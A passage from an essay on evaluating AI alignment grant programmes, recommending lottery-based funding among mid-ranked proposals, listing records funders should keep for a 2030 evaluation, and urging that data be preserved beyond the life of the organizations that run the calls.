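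The cleanest remedy is for UK AISI to draw lots in a later round. Reviewers would fund the clearly strong proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and choose at random among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation already does this when its reviewers can't rank one proposal above another. The funded and unfunded groups in the lottery would be small in any one round, but they would differ only by chance, and the results from several rounds could be combined.

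### What funders should record now

Every comparison above needs information that funders hold today and may not hold in 2030. Most of it is cheap to keep:

- the names and roles of everyone the award pays, including doctoral students, with a permanent researcher ID for each;
- whether each person had worked on alignment before, using a definition that the funder writes down now and keeps;
- the date on which the money actually ran out, including any extension;
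- reviewers' scores, and which proposals were funded only when more money arrived;
- the names of unsuccessful applicants, with their permission for an evaluator to contact them later;
- other alignment funding that each person receives during and after the award.

Permission to follow up with applicants is the most urgent item because it is hard to get afterwards. One extra question on the Future of Life Institute's 2015 application form could have kept its rejected applicants available as a comparison group. Applicants might worry that refusing would harm their chances, so reviewers shouldn't see the answers.

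NSF has made its awards easier to track than the other funders have. It told applicants to begin each project title with "SLES", so an outside evaluator could find the awards in its public database and start tracking the lead researchers without asking NSF for anything. It also required a list of personnel that included postdocs but not doctoral students.

Someone also has to keep the records until a call can be judged, and the organization or team that ran it may be gone by then. The Meridian Institute, the non-profit that first managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the Fast Grants weeks after the first awards. A funder that expects to judge its call in 2030 should give a copy of the data, under a confidentiality agreement, to a university group or another body that will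 probably still exist then. It should also set aside money for the check before it spends the rest on grants.
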